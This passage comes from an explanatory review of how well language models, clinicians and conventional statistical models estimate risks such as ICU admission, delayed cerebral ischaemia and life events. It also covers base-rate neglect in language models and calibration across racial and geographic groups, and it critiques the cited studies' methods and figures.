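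GPT-3.5's Brier score of 0.06 for intensive care is probably low because the outcome was rare, rather than because its estimates were good. A forecaster who gives every patient 0% gets a Brier score equal to the share who have the outcome. If about 6% of these patients went to intensive care, GPT-3.5 could have scored 0.06 by giving nearly everyone a probability close to 0%, which would also explain why its AUC is close to chance.

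The five examples cut GPT-4's Brier score for intensive care from 0.22 to 0.15 but barely changed its AUC. The examples may have shown the model how rare the outcome was. If none of five similar patients went to intensive care, a high estimate for the sixth is less plausible, but the model would still be poor at ranking patients by risk.

Two features of the design put the GPT models at a disadvantage. First, Brown and colleagues asked for a prediction and the model's confidence that it was correct. Asking directly for the chance of discharge might have produced better estimates. Second, the discharge task relied on 15 measures from the hospital's audit logs, which record how staff use patients' files. A model trained at Vanderbilt can learn which patterns of use come before a discharge there, but ordinary text contains almost nothing about them. The researchers had picked these measures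 because they were the most useful to a gradient-boosted tree.

The intensive care task is fairer because its inputs were facts any doctor would understand, such as age, vital signs on arrival and earlier hospital stays. The gap in AUC was even wider on this task.

GPT-5.1, which is newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also did worse than a specialized model. *TRIAGE* compares GPT-5.1, with no extra training, with neural networks designed for hospital measurements taken at irregular times. The comparison uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if most of the patients a model ranks as high-risk go on to have the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.1 scored 7 points lower than one of these networks, GRU-D, on one set of records and 47 points lower on another.

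Training a language model on patient outcomes closed the gap. The model trained in *TRIAGE* averaged 57.4 on the same measure over five sets of records, compared with 55.5 for GRU-D, and the average AUCs of the best models were almost equal. So language models without this training seem to do worse mainly because they were not trained on outcomes from the population in question.

### When only a few outcomes are known

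A hospital that treats a rare disease may not have enough patients to train a statistical model. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested whether a language model's general medical knowledge can make up for this. They used three sets of patient records:

- 1,205 patients with sepsis, of whom 191 died within 30 days
- 462 patients with stomach cancer, of whom 258 had cancer in their lymph nodes
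- 584 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, of whom 72 had a subtype called acute promyelocytic leukaemia

Bigan and Dufour gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the facts and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients in the prompt. They gave the same data to five conventional methods, including logistic regression and two neural networks pretrained on artificial tables. They then tested every method on 400 other patients and repeated this with nine different training groups.

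With 10 training patients, the language models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94 and beat every conventional method on all three diseases. With 20, they were still clearly ahead for sepsis and stomach cancer, but not for leukaemia. Conventional models needed about 50 patients to reach the AUC that the language models had with 10. On average, the language models' advantage therefore ends somewhere between 20 and 50 patients. The hospital data sets used by Brown and colleagues contained 28,880 and 393,576 records, which is hundreds or thousands of times more.

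The researchers also checked where the advantage came from by replacing "creatinine" and the other variable names with codes such as C1, rescaling the values, and labelling the outcomes 0 and 1. The statistical patterns stayed the same, but the language models' AUC dropped to the level of the conventional methods. Their predictions had relied much more on prior knowledge of sepsis or leukaemia than on patterns in the examples. Their results also varied much less from one training group to another, which makes sense if most of the ranking came from that knowledge.

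Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results, because all three data sets appeared after the models' training cutoff. This precaution was possible in few of the other comparisons.

The conventional methods had an almost impossible task with 10 patients, though. A sepsis training group of that size contained one or two deaths, from which a method had to learn how 20 different measurements affect the risk. In practice, a hospital with so few patients would probably borrow a formula fitted to thousands of patients elsewhere, and the study doesn't include one. The same objection applies to its claim about new uses in small clinical trials. (Both researchers work at TinyPred, a company in Paris, so an independent replication would be valuable.)

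The language models' advantage was also in ranking people by risk. Their raw token probabilities were nearly all close to 0% or 100% and had very high Brier scores, so a doctor could not have used them as risk estimates without recalibration.

### Predicting the next event in a life

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on life histories from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They turned each person's record into a written list of events, such as starting an apprenticeship, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They trained the model on 52,485 people and tested it on 13,121 others.

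One test cut each history off at a random point and asked for the next event and the person's age when it happened.

| | Right event | Right event and age | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting the event but much better at predicting its timing. The paper's abstract reports a threefold improvement over the best alternatives, but LifeSentence's 35.3% is about 2.4 times XGBoost's 15.0%. Liu and colleagues also assigned a retirement age of 67 to everyone without a recorded early retirement, so a model could get some ages right by learning that rule.

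The model's training data probably didn't include these people's histories, because researchers need permission to use the survey's individual records and aren't allowed to share them.

None of these figures measures calibration, because LifeSentence names one next event instead of giving a probability for each. Suppose a 78-year-old has a 30% chance that her next event is death and a 45% chance that it is a new diagnosis. "Diagnosis" is the best single answer, but it leaves out her substantial risk of death. This may be happening in the study. When death was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it 30% of the time, compared with 10% for XGBoost, and otherwise nearly always predicted a diagnosis.

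Liu and colleagues generate a single future for each person. Repeated sampling would give outcome probabilities, for example by generating a person's future 1,000 times and counting how many include a heart attack before 70. Liu and colleagues write that the model needs calibrated estimates of uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

### Two specialists and GPT-5.5

The most detailed recent comparison with clinicians comes from an intensive care unit in Antalya, Turkey. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, studied 216 patients who had bled around the brain from a burst artery. Some people with this kind of bleeding later lose blood supply to part of the brain, usually between days 3 and 14, which is called delayed cerebral ischaemia. A panel of three doctors judged that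 60 of the patients had developed it and 141 had not, and could not decide on the other 15.

GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk three times, using the records from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, then from days 1, 3 and 5. All three saw the same facts. The model gave a whole-number percentage, but the specialists chose one of four ranges: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%.

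| | Day 1 | Days 1 and 3 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: GPT-5.5, exact percentages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| AUC: GPT-5.5, put into the four ranges | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AUC: first specialist | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| AUC: second specialist | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Calibration slope: GPT-5.5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Calibration intercept: GPT-5.5 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.35 |

The difference in format matters because a specialist has to give the same answer for risks of 5% and 24%, and such ties can lower the AUC. When Ay and colleagues put the model's percentages into the same four ranges, its AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.04. With both in the same format, the first specialist ranked patients better than the model on day 1, with an AUC 0.058 higher (95% interval 0.012 to 0.109).

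The study's main conclusion is that the model was "non-inferior" to the specialists, meaning that the data rule out an AUC more than 0.10 below theirs. This margin is generous, because a specialist with an AUC of 0.72 is 0.22 above guessing, and a model could lose nearly half of that advantage and still count as non-inferior. With the four ranges, the model met this standard only at the second and third assessments.

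The model was well calibrated compared with most results in earlier sections. Its day 1 estimates were about right on average but slightly too extreme. By the third assessment, the estimates had about the right spread but were too high, so a stated risk of 30% corresponded to an actual rate of about 23%. These figures are uncertain because there were only 60 cases. The Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189, compared with 0.21 for giving every patient the group's rate of 30%. The model's individual estimates therefore reduced the error by only 10% to 13%.

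The study can't show whether the specialists were better or worse calibrated because the researchers replaced each range with its midpoint. A specialist who believed a patient's risk was 3% was counted as estimating 12.5%.

The later estimates were also not purely predictive, because 16 of the 60 patients already showed signs of the complication by day 5, and their records could reflect it. When the researchers excluded these patients, the model's AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 at the three assessments, so the apparent improvement disappeared.

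The patients' records came from one hospital and the prompts were in Turkish, so the model is unlikely to have seen these cases in training. The specialists might have recognised a few patients, because they had worked in the same unit for years and regularly treated such cases, though the researchers withheld the outcomes. But they had to judge from a list of facts without examining anyone. The study excluded patients who died before day 5, so its results do not apply to the most severe cases.

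### Fewer missed cases, more false alarms

Each forecaster also rated patients as low, moderate or high risk. GPT-5.5 did look better than the specialists in one respect, which was avoiding low ratings for patients who went on to develop the complication. Such ratings could delay treatment. Of the 60 patients who developed the complication, the model rated seven as low risk on day 1, three at the second assessment and two at the third. The first specialist rated between seven and nine of them as low risk at each assessment, and the second between 10 and 14.

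But the model rated patients as low risk less often than the specialists did, whether or not the patients developed the complication. Among patients who stayed free of it, the model rated 31% of assessments as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. At each assessment, about 32 more of the 141 unaffected patients would therefore have seemed to need extra scans or closer monitoring. Ay and colleagues conclude that the model was more cautious but no better at distinguishing patients who would develop the complication from those who wouldn't, which fits its slightly lower AUC.

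The hospital might prefer the model's cautious ratings if a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary scan. But it could get a similar effect by asking the specialists to rate patients as "low risk" only when they are especially sure. The number of missed cases alone is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, because a forecaster could miss no cases by rating nobody as low risk.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 how confident it was in each estimate. Its confidence averaged about 74% when its prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. Repeating the question in new conversations changed the estimated risk by only 4 points on average, but consistent estimates can still be inaccurate.

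### Written cases with agreed answers

Other comparisons use written cases, with the right answers taken from experts or published research. An early one, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-4's and practitioners' estimates of the probability of a disease before and after a test.

Those practitioners set a low standard. Their median estimate for the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram was 5%. A model that answered 1% would be much closer to the evidence but still at least three times too high. Morgan and colleagues published their cases and answers in 2021, so a model tested in 2023 may have learned from them. The cases also don't describe real patients, so they can't be used to test calibration directly.

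*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and eight doctors on 30 invented patients. The models and doctors placed each patient in one of three cardiovascular risk classes under European guidelines, and a committee of three cardiologists decided the right class. For most patients, the guidelines use SCORE2, a formula that estimates the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. Patients with certain conditions, such as existing heart disease, are classified without it.

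The study measures agreement with the committee by weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and an error of two classes counts more than an error of one. The doctors' pooled kappa was 0.52. Among the models, GPT-4o had the highest kappa at 0.69, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest at 0.40. Ferreira Santos and colleagues write that five of the 11 models equalled or beat the doctors, but their results show eight models with a kappa of at least 0.52. The count is also eight for the Portuguese versions of the cases, the ones the doctors read.

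The evidence that models beat doctors is weak. There were only 30 cases, and the 95% intervals for the doctors (0.28 to 0.67) and GPT-4o (0.44 to 0.84) overlap. Individual doctors ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the best of them did better than every model.

Risk classes are also not probabilities, and the models' classes often contradicted their own percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's class matched its estimate of the ten-year risk in only 15 of 40 answers. Most of the models gave lower percentages than SCORE2, and ten of the 11 put patients in too low a class more often than too high a one. GPT-5.5 overestimated risk in Antalya, so language models don't always err in the same direction on medical risk.

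The models extracted age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other standard risk factors almost perfectly, but were much worse at using them to estimate risk. When the researchers put the extracted values into the SCORE2 formula themselves, every model's kappa on the 20 patients eligible for the formula rose, from between 0.15 and 0.61 to between 0.85 and 0.90. The high agreement is partly due to the committee following guidelines based on the same formula. Still, the result suggests that when a good formula exists, it is sensible to use a language model to extract the risk factors from the notes and a calculator to compute the percentage.

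### Comparing all three at once

An ideal study would test a language model, clinicians and an actuarial score on the same real patients. The Antalya study comes close, because the researchers also measured how well three standard severity grades ranked the patients. SEBES, which grades early brain swelling on a scan, had an AUC of 0.72, and the other two had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.67.

SEBES alone therefore ranked patients about as well on day 1 as GPT-5.5 or either specialist did, even though all three forecasters were given the SEBES grade, the other two grades and many more facts. The intervals are wide, but there is no sign that the additional information improved the model's ranking much.

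Other comparisons with published scores have similar results. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study by Amacher and colleagues that gave GPT-4 the 16 facts used by standard scores for patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. GPT-4 predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.85, about as well as the scores. For the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 ranked people about as well as existing clinical scores, and another that found its estimates poorly calibrated.

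So language models without special training seem to rank patients about as well as simple published scores, and much worse than models trained on many local patients. How they compare with clinicians depends on the clinicians. In another study covered by the review, GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.82 when predicting which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube. Specialists performed comparably, while other doctors had an AUC of 0.66.

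*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) compares four clinicians and two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a trained neural network rather than an actuarial score. They predict outcomes such as death and the need for a ventilator. The paper scores them with the Youden index, which is the share of patients with the outcome whom a forecaster flags, minus the share of patients without it whom the forecaster also flags. The index depends only on yes-or-no decisions, so two clinicians who flag the same patient get the same credit even if one puts his chance of dying at 55% and the other at 99%.

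None of these studies reports calibration for a language model, clinicians and an actuarial score on the same patients. Ay and colleagues could have done so by having the specialists write down percentages and by using a table of how often earlier patients with each SEBES grade developed the complication.

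## Does knowing more about a person make the estimate better or only more confident?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a risk can tell it far more than any table records, such as a full medical history or an account of a person's childhood. The extra facts help if they predict the outcome and the forecaster gives them the right weight. But a long, vivid account can make the forecaster more confident without making the forecast more accurate.

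### More pages, more confidence

In an experiment first published in 1965 and reprinted as *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 1982), 32 judges, some of them clinical psychologists, read one man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and rated how sure they were. Between the first instalment and the last, their average accuracy rose from 26.0% to 27.8%, while their average confidence rose from 33.2% to 52.8%. Their overconfidence therefore grew from about 7 percentage points to 25.

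The experiment used only one case, and the questions were very hard. Each had five possible answers, so guessing would have got 20% right, and judges who had read the complete history got only 28%. The text may not have contained anything that could answer the questions. The result therefore shows that people can become much more confident when extra information doesn't help them, but not that extra information is useless in general.

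Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie reported a similar pattern in 2008. Their participants included football fans, who predicted the results of college games from successive batches of statistics. As the fans received more statistics, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. The researchers suggested that people don't allow for their limited ability to combine many facts.

These experiments tested people, and they measured confidence in answers rather than outcome probabilities. A language model can process every page of a long record and may still weigh the contents poorly.

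### How far should a detail move the estimate?

A sensible estimate starts from the base rate, and a fact should move it only as far as the fact predicts the outcome. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

P / (1 − P) = B / (1 − B) × D.

Here B is the base rate, P is the new probability, and D is the likelihood ratio, which is the fact's frequency among people who have the outcome divided by its frequency among people who don't. If the fact is equally common in both groups, D is 1 and the estimate should not change, however memorable the fact is.

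Suppose Jason is one of 100 professors, all of whom teach either computer science or humanities. His description fits computer scientists four times as often as it fits humanities professors, so D is 4. If 75 of the 100 are computer scientists, the odds that he is one are 3 × 4 = 12, or 92%. If only 25 are, the odds are 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, or 57%. The first odds are nine times the second, and this would be true for any description, because D is the same in both cases and cancels out. A researcher therefore doesn't need to know how informative the description is to check whether a forecaster uses the base rate properly.

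Learning more about someone can move the estimate closer to the base rate. Karl, the young prisoner in the earlier example, had a 40% chance of reoffending according to a table based on age, when the base rate was 30%. Adding that he had a job lowered his estimate to 25%, which is closer to the base rate.

Across a whole group, though, calibrated scores do spread out as they draw on more predictive facts. For calibrated scores,

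Brier score = B(1 − B) − variance of the scores,

where B(1 − B) is the Brier score from giving everyone the base rate. For the 400 prisoners that is 0.21. The scores in the age table have a variance of 0.010 and a Brier score of 0.200. Adding employment raises the variance to 0.0325 and lowers the Brier score to about 0.178. If a forecaster's scores spread out after it reads more and the Brier score doesn't fall by the same amount, the scores were miscalibrated before or have become so. When they were calibrated to begin with, a shortfall means they are now too extreme.

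### One description, two base rates

In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) asked six models for the probability that a professor named Jason was a computer scientist. The prompt explained that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors and written a description of each. In one version, 75 of them were computer scientists and 25 taught humanities, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The model then read Jason's description, picked at random from the 100. It was either neutral or fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist or a humanities professor. Li and Rui asked each question many times and averaged the answers.

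| | Neutral description: at 75% / at 25% | Computer science stereotype: at 75% / at 25% | Ratio of odds for the stereotype (should be 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% / 25% | 78% / 74% | 1.25 |
| GPT-4 | 75% / 25% | 82% / 79% | 1.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% / 25% | 76% / 65% | 1.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% / 27% | 89% / 76% | 2.58 |
| Mistral Large | 75% / 50% | 84% / 77% | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% / 25% | 88% / 83% | 1.52 |
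| People in earlier studies | 63% / 43% | 81% / 67% | 2.02 |

(The studies of people used base rates of 70% and 30%, for which the right ratio is about 5.4.)

Four of the six models gave the base rate for the neutral description, which is correct because that description favours neither group. All six gave almost the same answer for the stereotype, whichever group was larger. GPT-4o put the probability that the person was a computer scientist at 78% when computer scientists were the larger group and 74% when they were the smaller one. The first answer implies that the description is 1.2 times as common among computer scientists as in the other group, and the second implies that it is 8.5 times as common, so at least one answer is wrong. If 8.5 is correct, the first answer should have been 96%, and if 1.2 is correct, the second should have been 28%.

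Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. Li and Rui attribute it to representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. People made the error even with the neutral description, where most of the models made no error. With the stereotype, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's odds changed more than people's did, even though people had been given a smaller change in the base rate. Most of these models could therefore use a base rate correctly, but they largely stopped using it once the description resembled a type.

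Suppose the correct answers are the 92% and 57% from the worked example, and a model gives 76% in both settings. Its estimate is 16 points too low where the outcome is common and 19 points too high where it is less common. This kind of error might partly explain the calibration curves described earlier, in which a model's scores were too high or too low for nearly everyone in a data set, but none of these studies tested that link.

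### When the prompt leaves out the base rate

Most users won't state a base rate. Li and Rui tested this case with a description of a graduate student called Adam, written to resemble students of agricultural and veterinary science. That field was the smallest of three. Computer science had 4 to 7 times as many students, and business administration had 4 to 10 times as many. Five models estimated the probability that Adam belonged to each field and, separately, rated how similar he was to its students.

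The models' probabilities closely followed the similarity ratings, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. They correlated negatively with field size (−0.88 to −0.95), and the models gave the highest probabilities to the smallest field. That could be reasonable if the description were strong evidence. Li and Rui argue that it was weak, but they rely on the models' own estimates of how common such a description would be in each field, which is not an independent check.

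GPT-4o's inconsistent base rates were a clearer sign of trouble. When asked directly, it estimated that 2% to 4% of students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but when it worked out Adam's probability step by step, it used shares between 10% and 30%. A model that is asked for the base rate first may therefore not use that figure later.

Li and Rui suggest that the habit comes from training on human preferences. In one stage of this training, developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. With r as the score that the reward model gives an answer, the penalty for each pair is

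−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Each comparison has exactly one answer of each kind, so how common either kind is plays no part. Training of this sort may reward attention to the features that distinguish two categories and teach nothing about their size. It is a conjecture that they did not test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, point to a simpler possible source, which is that people make these errors throughout the text that models learn from.

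### Does a better prompt help?

In Jason's case, when Li and Rui asked the models to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the models worked through Bayes' rule step by step and the bias disappeared. The same approach mostly failed for Adam. Li and Rui tried four prompts that put increasing emphasis on Bayes' rule, and GPT-4o carried out the full calculation only with the last one, using the unreliable base rates described above. The instruction seems to help much only when the prompt contains the base rate.

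General advice to be rational helps less. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that telling models to think of themselves as rational investors made their answers only modestly more rational. Huang and colleagues found that instructions meant to counteract errors of judgment made those errors slightly worse in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their test combines base-rate neglect with other errors, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so it can't show how the instructions affected base-rate neglect alone.

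Bini and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten of their questions about beliefs rationally, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro did so for only two. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro's odds ratio in Jason's case was 2.58, when it should have been 9. It may have done better on the belief questions because they came from classic psychology experiments, which textbooks discuss at length. Li and Rui also found that the strongest models did well on problems that supplied every number Bayes' rule needs, but a description of a real person doesn't supply a likelihood ratio.

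The models in all three studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for models in use in late 2026. The test is easy to repeat on any of those models because it needs only one description and two base rates, not outcome data.

### Adding facts to a census record

The experiments with Jason and Adam held the description fixed. In the experiment described earlier, Cruz and colleagues varied how much they told the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B about real people. They added two facts at each step and measured outcome probabilities.

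The formula for calibrated scores can be used to estimate how much the scores should have varied. On this question, giving everyone the base rate results in a Brier score of 0.23. The XGBoost classifier, which was almost perfectly calibrated, scored 0.13 using all ten facts. The variance of its scores must therefore have been about 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. The standard deviation for the base version of Mixtral never exceeded 0.06, so its scores varied much too little however many facts it had. The standard deviation for the tuned version reached 0.41, higher than XGBoost's, although XGBoost ranked people better.

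Extra facts therefore moved both versions' confidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The experiment covered only one pair of models and only their token probabilities. The probabilities a tuned model states in words or digits might behave differently, since with the full set of facts they were better calibrated than token probabilities for most tuned models.

The study of brain haemorrhage patients in Antalya tested the stated probabilities of a newer model, GPT-5.5. As the model received records from later days, its estimates became too high on average, but not too extreme. The extra records didn't clearly improve its ranking of patients.

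### Diagnosing a patient partway through a consultation

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, withheld clinical information in a more natural way, by cutting consultations short. (They are not the Ren and colleagues who tested models on 31 data sets.) The 583 cases came from simulated patients, doctor–patient dialogues, and medical exams with the answer options removed. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 first saw a single exchange or sentence from each case, and then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it. At each stage the model named a diagnosis, and the researchers used 27 methods to measure its confidence in that answer.

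The models' accuracy rose roughly linearly as they saw more of the case, unlike that of Oskamp's judges. The models' stated confidence rose too. Across the six stages, the correlation between average stated confidence and accuracy was at least 0.98 for GPT-4.1 on all three sources, and between 0.87 and 0.97 for Llama 3.1.

Those correlations are impressive, but, as with clinicians' confidence, they don't establish calibration. Stated confidence also did a poor job of separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, with an AUC of only about 0.63 to 0.68. A doctor could learn from the model's confidence that it had been given more of the case, but not much about whether the diagnosis was right.

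Token probabilities tracked the amount of information less reliably, partly because models split medical terms into several tokens. Llama 3.1 wrote one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", as five tokens. The first had a very low probability, but the other four had high probabilities once the first was written. The average over all five was 75%, which hides the low probability of the first token, the only point where the model was choosing between diagnoses.

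### Repeating a fact, and noticing a missing one

A forecaster's estimate shouldn't change when someone repeats a fact in other words. Ren and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase one or two exchanges from a dialogue and adding the paraphrases to the end, which left the patient's symptoms unchanged. Yet for a typical case, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's stated confidence across versions was about 48% of its average, compared with 15% for the average token probability.

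Ren and colleagues don't report whether the repetition raised or lowered confidence, so the result isn't evidence that longer text raises the model's confidence. But if one doctor writes the same symptom three times and another writes it once, the model may give different numbers for equally ill patients, so comparing patients whose notes differ in length or style requires caution.

The researchers' own method, MedConf, is designed to account for missing information. After the model proposes a diagnosis, MedConf looks up medical passages about that disease and lists the symptoms a patient should have. It marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, then gives a confidence rating. In their example, the model suggests appendicitis for a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms have not come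 up yet, so the rating is only 30 out of 100.

MedConf separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than any of the 27 other methods in all six combinations of model and data source, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. The researchers also used each method to determine when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions. With average token probability, the doctor stopped after about 5 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With plain stated confidence, the doctor stopped after 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time. With MedConf, the doctor reached the same accuracy after 18. The comparison depends partly on the confidence threshold for stopping, and the patients were virtual, but it shows how early confidence can reduce accuracy by ending the questioning too soon.

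### A warning is different from a missing fact

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict the finding that models become less confident when they have less information. It reports that confidence stays high when clinical information is uncertain or missing. The researchers gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and recorded the models' confidence in their answers. In the first experiment, they added warnings that details might be missing or ambiguous. The strongest warning told the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

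| | Accuracy: no warning | Accuracy: strongest warning | Stated confidence: no warning | Stated confidence: strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 80% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 68% | 90% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 75% | 91% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 99% | 97% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the models' steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But they added only a warning sentence and left every clinical fact in place. Accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same. If GPT-5 had responded to the strongest warning by cutting its confidence to 60%, it would have been underconfident by 24 points. Mistral 7B was extremely overconfident, but it was just as overconfident without a warning.

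In the second experiment, the researchers again included all the clinical facts but replaced the correct answer with an option for insufficient information. GPT-4o chose the new option 38% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, while the other models' averages were 86% or higher.

GPT-5 was therefore still overconfident by 50 points, but it was less often wrong with high confidence. Wrong answers with a confidence of about 80% or more made up 19% of its replies, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. Both models too readily treat the list as containing the right answer, which would matter if a doctor asked a chatbot to choose among three diagnoses and the patient had a fourth. This experiment doesn't test the effect of gaps in a patient's record, but the shortened consultations do, and in those, stated confidence fell along with accuracy.

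### One sentence that settles the question

Free text can contain a fact that outweighs everything in the table. Ruth, the frail patient with a 30% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days, might have a nurse's note saying she is booked for surgery in two weeks. If notes like that appear for 20% of the frail patients who return and 0.2% of those who don't, D is 100. The odds then rise from 3/7 to about 43, and the probability from 30% to 98%. A formula with no column for planned surgery would still give her 30%.

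A language model could find that sentence, which is the best argument for giving it the notes. But such facts are rare, and only about 12 of the 200 frail patients would have this one in their notes. For the other 188, its absence should lower the estimate from 30% to about 26%. Their notes will contain many other details that feel personal and revealing but have a D close to 1. A forecaster who gives those details as much weight as the surgery booking will be right about Ruth but overconfident about most of the others.

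*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) examines how much extensive data about a person helps predict their life, using a long-running survey of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. Researchers had questioned the children's parents, carers and teachers, and later the children themselves, from birth to the age of nine. This produced more than 15,000 features for predicting 484 outcomes at age 15, such as whether the child had been suspended from school, how healthy the child felt and what the household earned.

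They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on data from 2,121 families, and measured success with R². For a yes-or-no outcome this is

R² = 1 − Brier score / Brier score from giving everyone the base rate,

with a small adjustment because they took the base rate from the training data. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the base rate scores 0. The median across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than the average.

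The extra facts added little, even for outcomes that the models predicted well. Cantrell and colleagues compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single feature, and the median improvement in R² was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was 0.06. For height at 15, the complex models scored 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression that used only the child's sex. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine to that regression nearly closed the gap.

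For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 30%, an R² of 0.03 lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to about 0.204. By the formula for calibrated scores, the standard deviation of the forecasts is then about 8 points. A calibrated forecaster with as much predictive information as these models got from nine years of a child's life would typically give estimates between 22% and 38%. An estimate of 85% from a chatbot that has read a long life story implies much more predictive information than these models had.

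A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. In the example of the 1,000 hospital patients, Forecaster B had an R² of only 0.11 but could help a nurse choose whom to telephone. The horizon also matters, since six years is much longer than the 30 days in Ruth's case. And 2,121 families may be too few to learn from 15,000 features, so some of the failure could be due to the methods rather than the data.

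None of the models was a language model, and none read free text. Prior knowledge might help a language model pick out the few features that matter. It did so for hospitals with only ten patients to learn from, but the advantage disappeared by about 50 patients. In an earlier competition, hundreds of researchers predicted six outcomes from the same survey and their best results were similar, which suggests that the methods here weren't unusually weak.

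Which facts someone collects can matter more than how many. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Sivak and colleagues predicted births and adoptions from a small survey and from a much larger set of government registry records. The survey gave better predictions, largely because it included a question about whether people intended to have children.

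## Do the estimates hold for every group, and for each person within it?

A calibration test pools everyone with the same score, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients from a town and 1,000 from the surrounding villages on their chance of returning within 30 days.

| Score | Town patients who return | Village patients who return | All patients who return |
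|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 of 200 (15%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| 10% | 40 of 800 (5%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) |

The ECE is 0 over all 2,000 patients but 0.07 within the town and 0.07 within the villages. Every score in the town is twice the true rate, and every score in the villages is two-thirds of the true rate or less. If a nurse visits everyone with a score above 20%, she visits 200 town patients whose risk is 15% and none of the 800 village patients with the same risk.

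Calibration within groups is a stricter requirement that rules this out. If G is the group a person belongs to, it requires

P[Y = 1 | score = r, G = g] = r

for every score r and every group g. The hospital could meet it by taking into account where each patient lives.

Scores that are right for women and for villagers can still be wrong for village women. An algorithm called multicalibration corrects scores across many overlapping groups. Each group's calibration curve also needs enough data, with a suggested minimum of 200 people who had the event and 200 who didn't. Only 70 of the town patients returned, so that group falls short of the minimum.

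### Income estimates by race

In their census study, Cruz and colleagues drew separate calibration curves for the three largest racial groups in the data. The instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest gaps. On average, they scored Black respondents 17 and 13 points lower, respectively, than Asian respondents with the same true chance of earning more than $50,000.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score above 50%. With a 17-point gap, an Asian applicant might score 60% and get the loan, while a Black applicant with the same chance of a high income scores 43% and does not. If the score estimated the chance of reoffending, a score that was too low would help the person instead.

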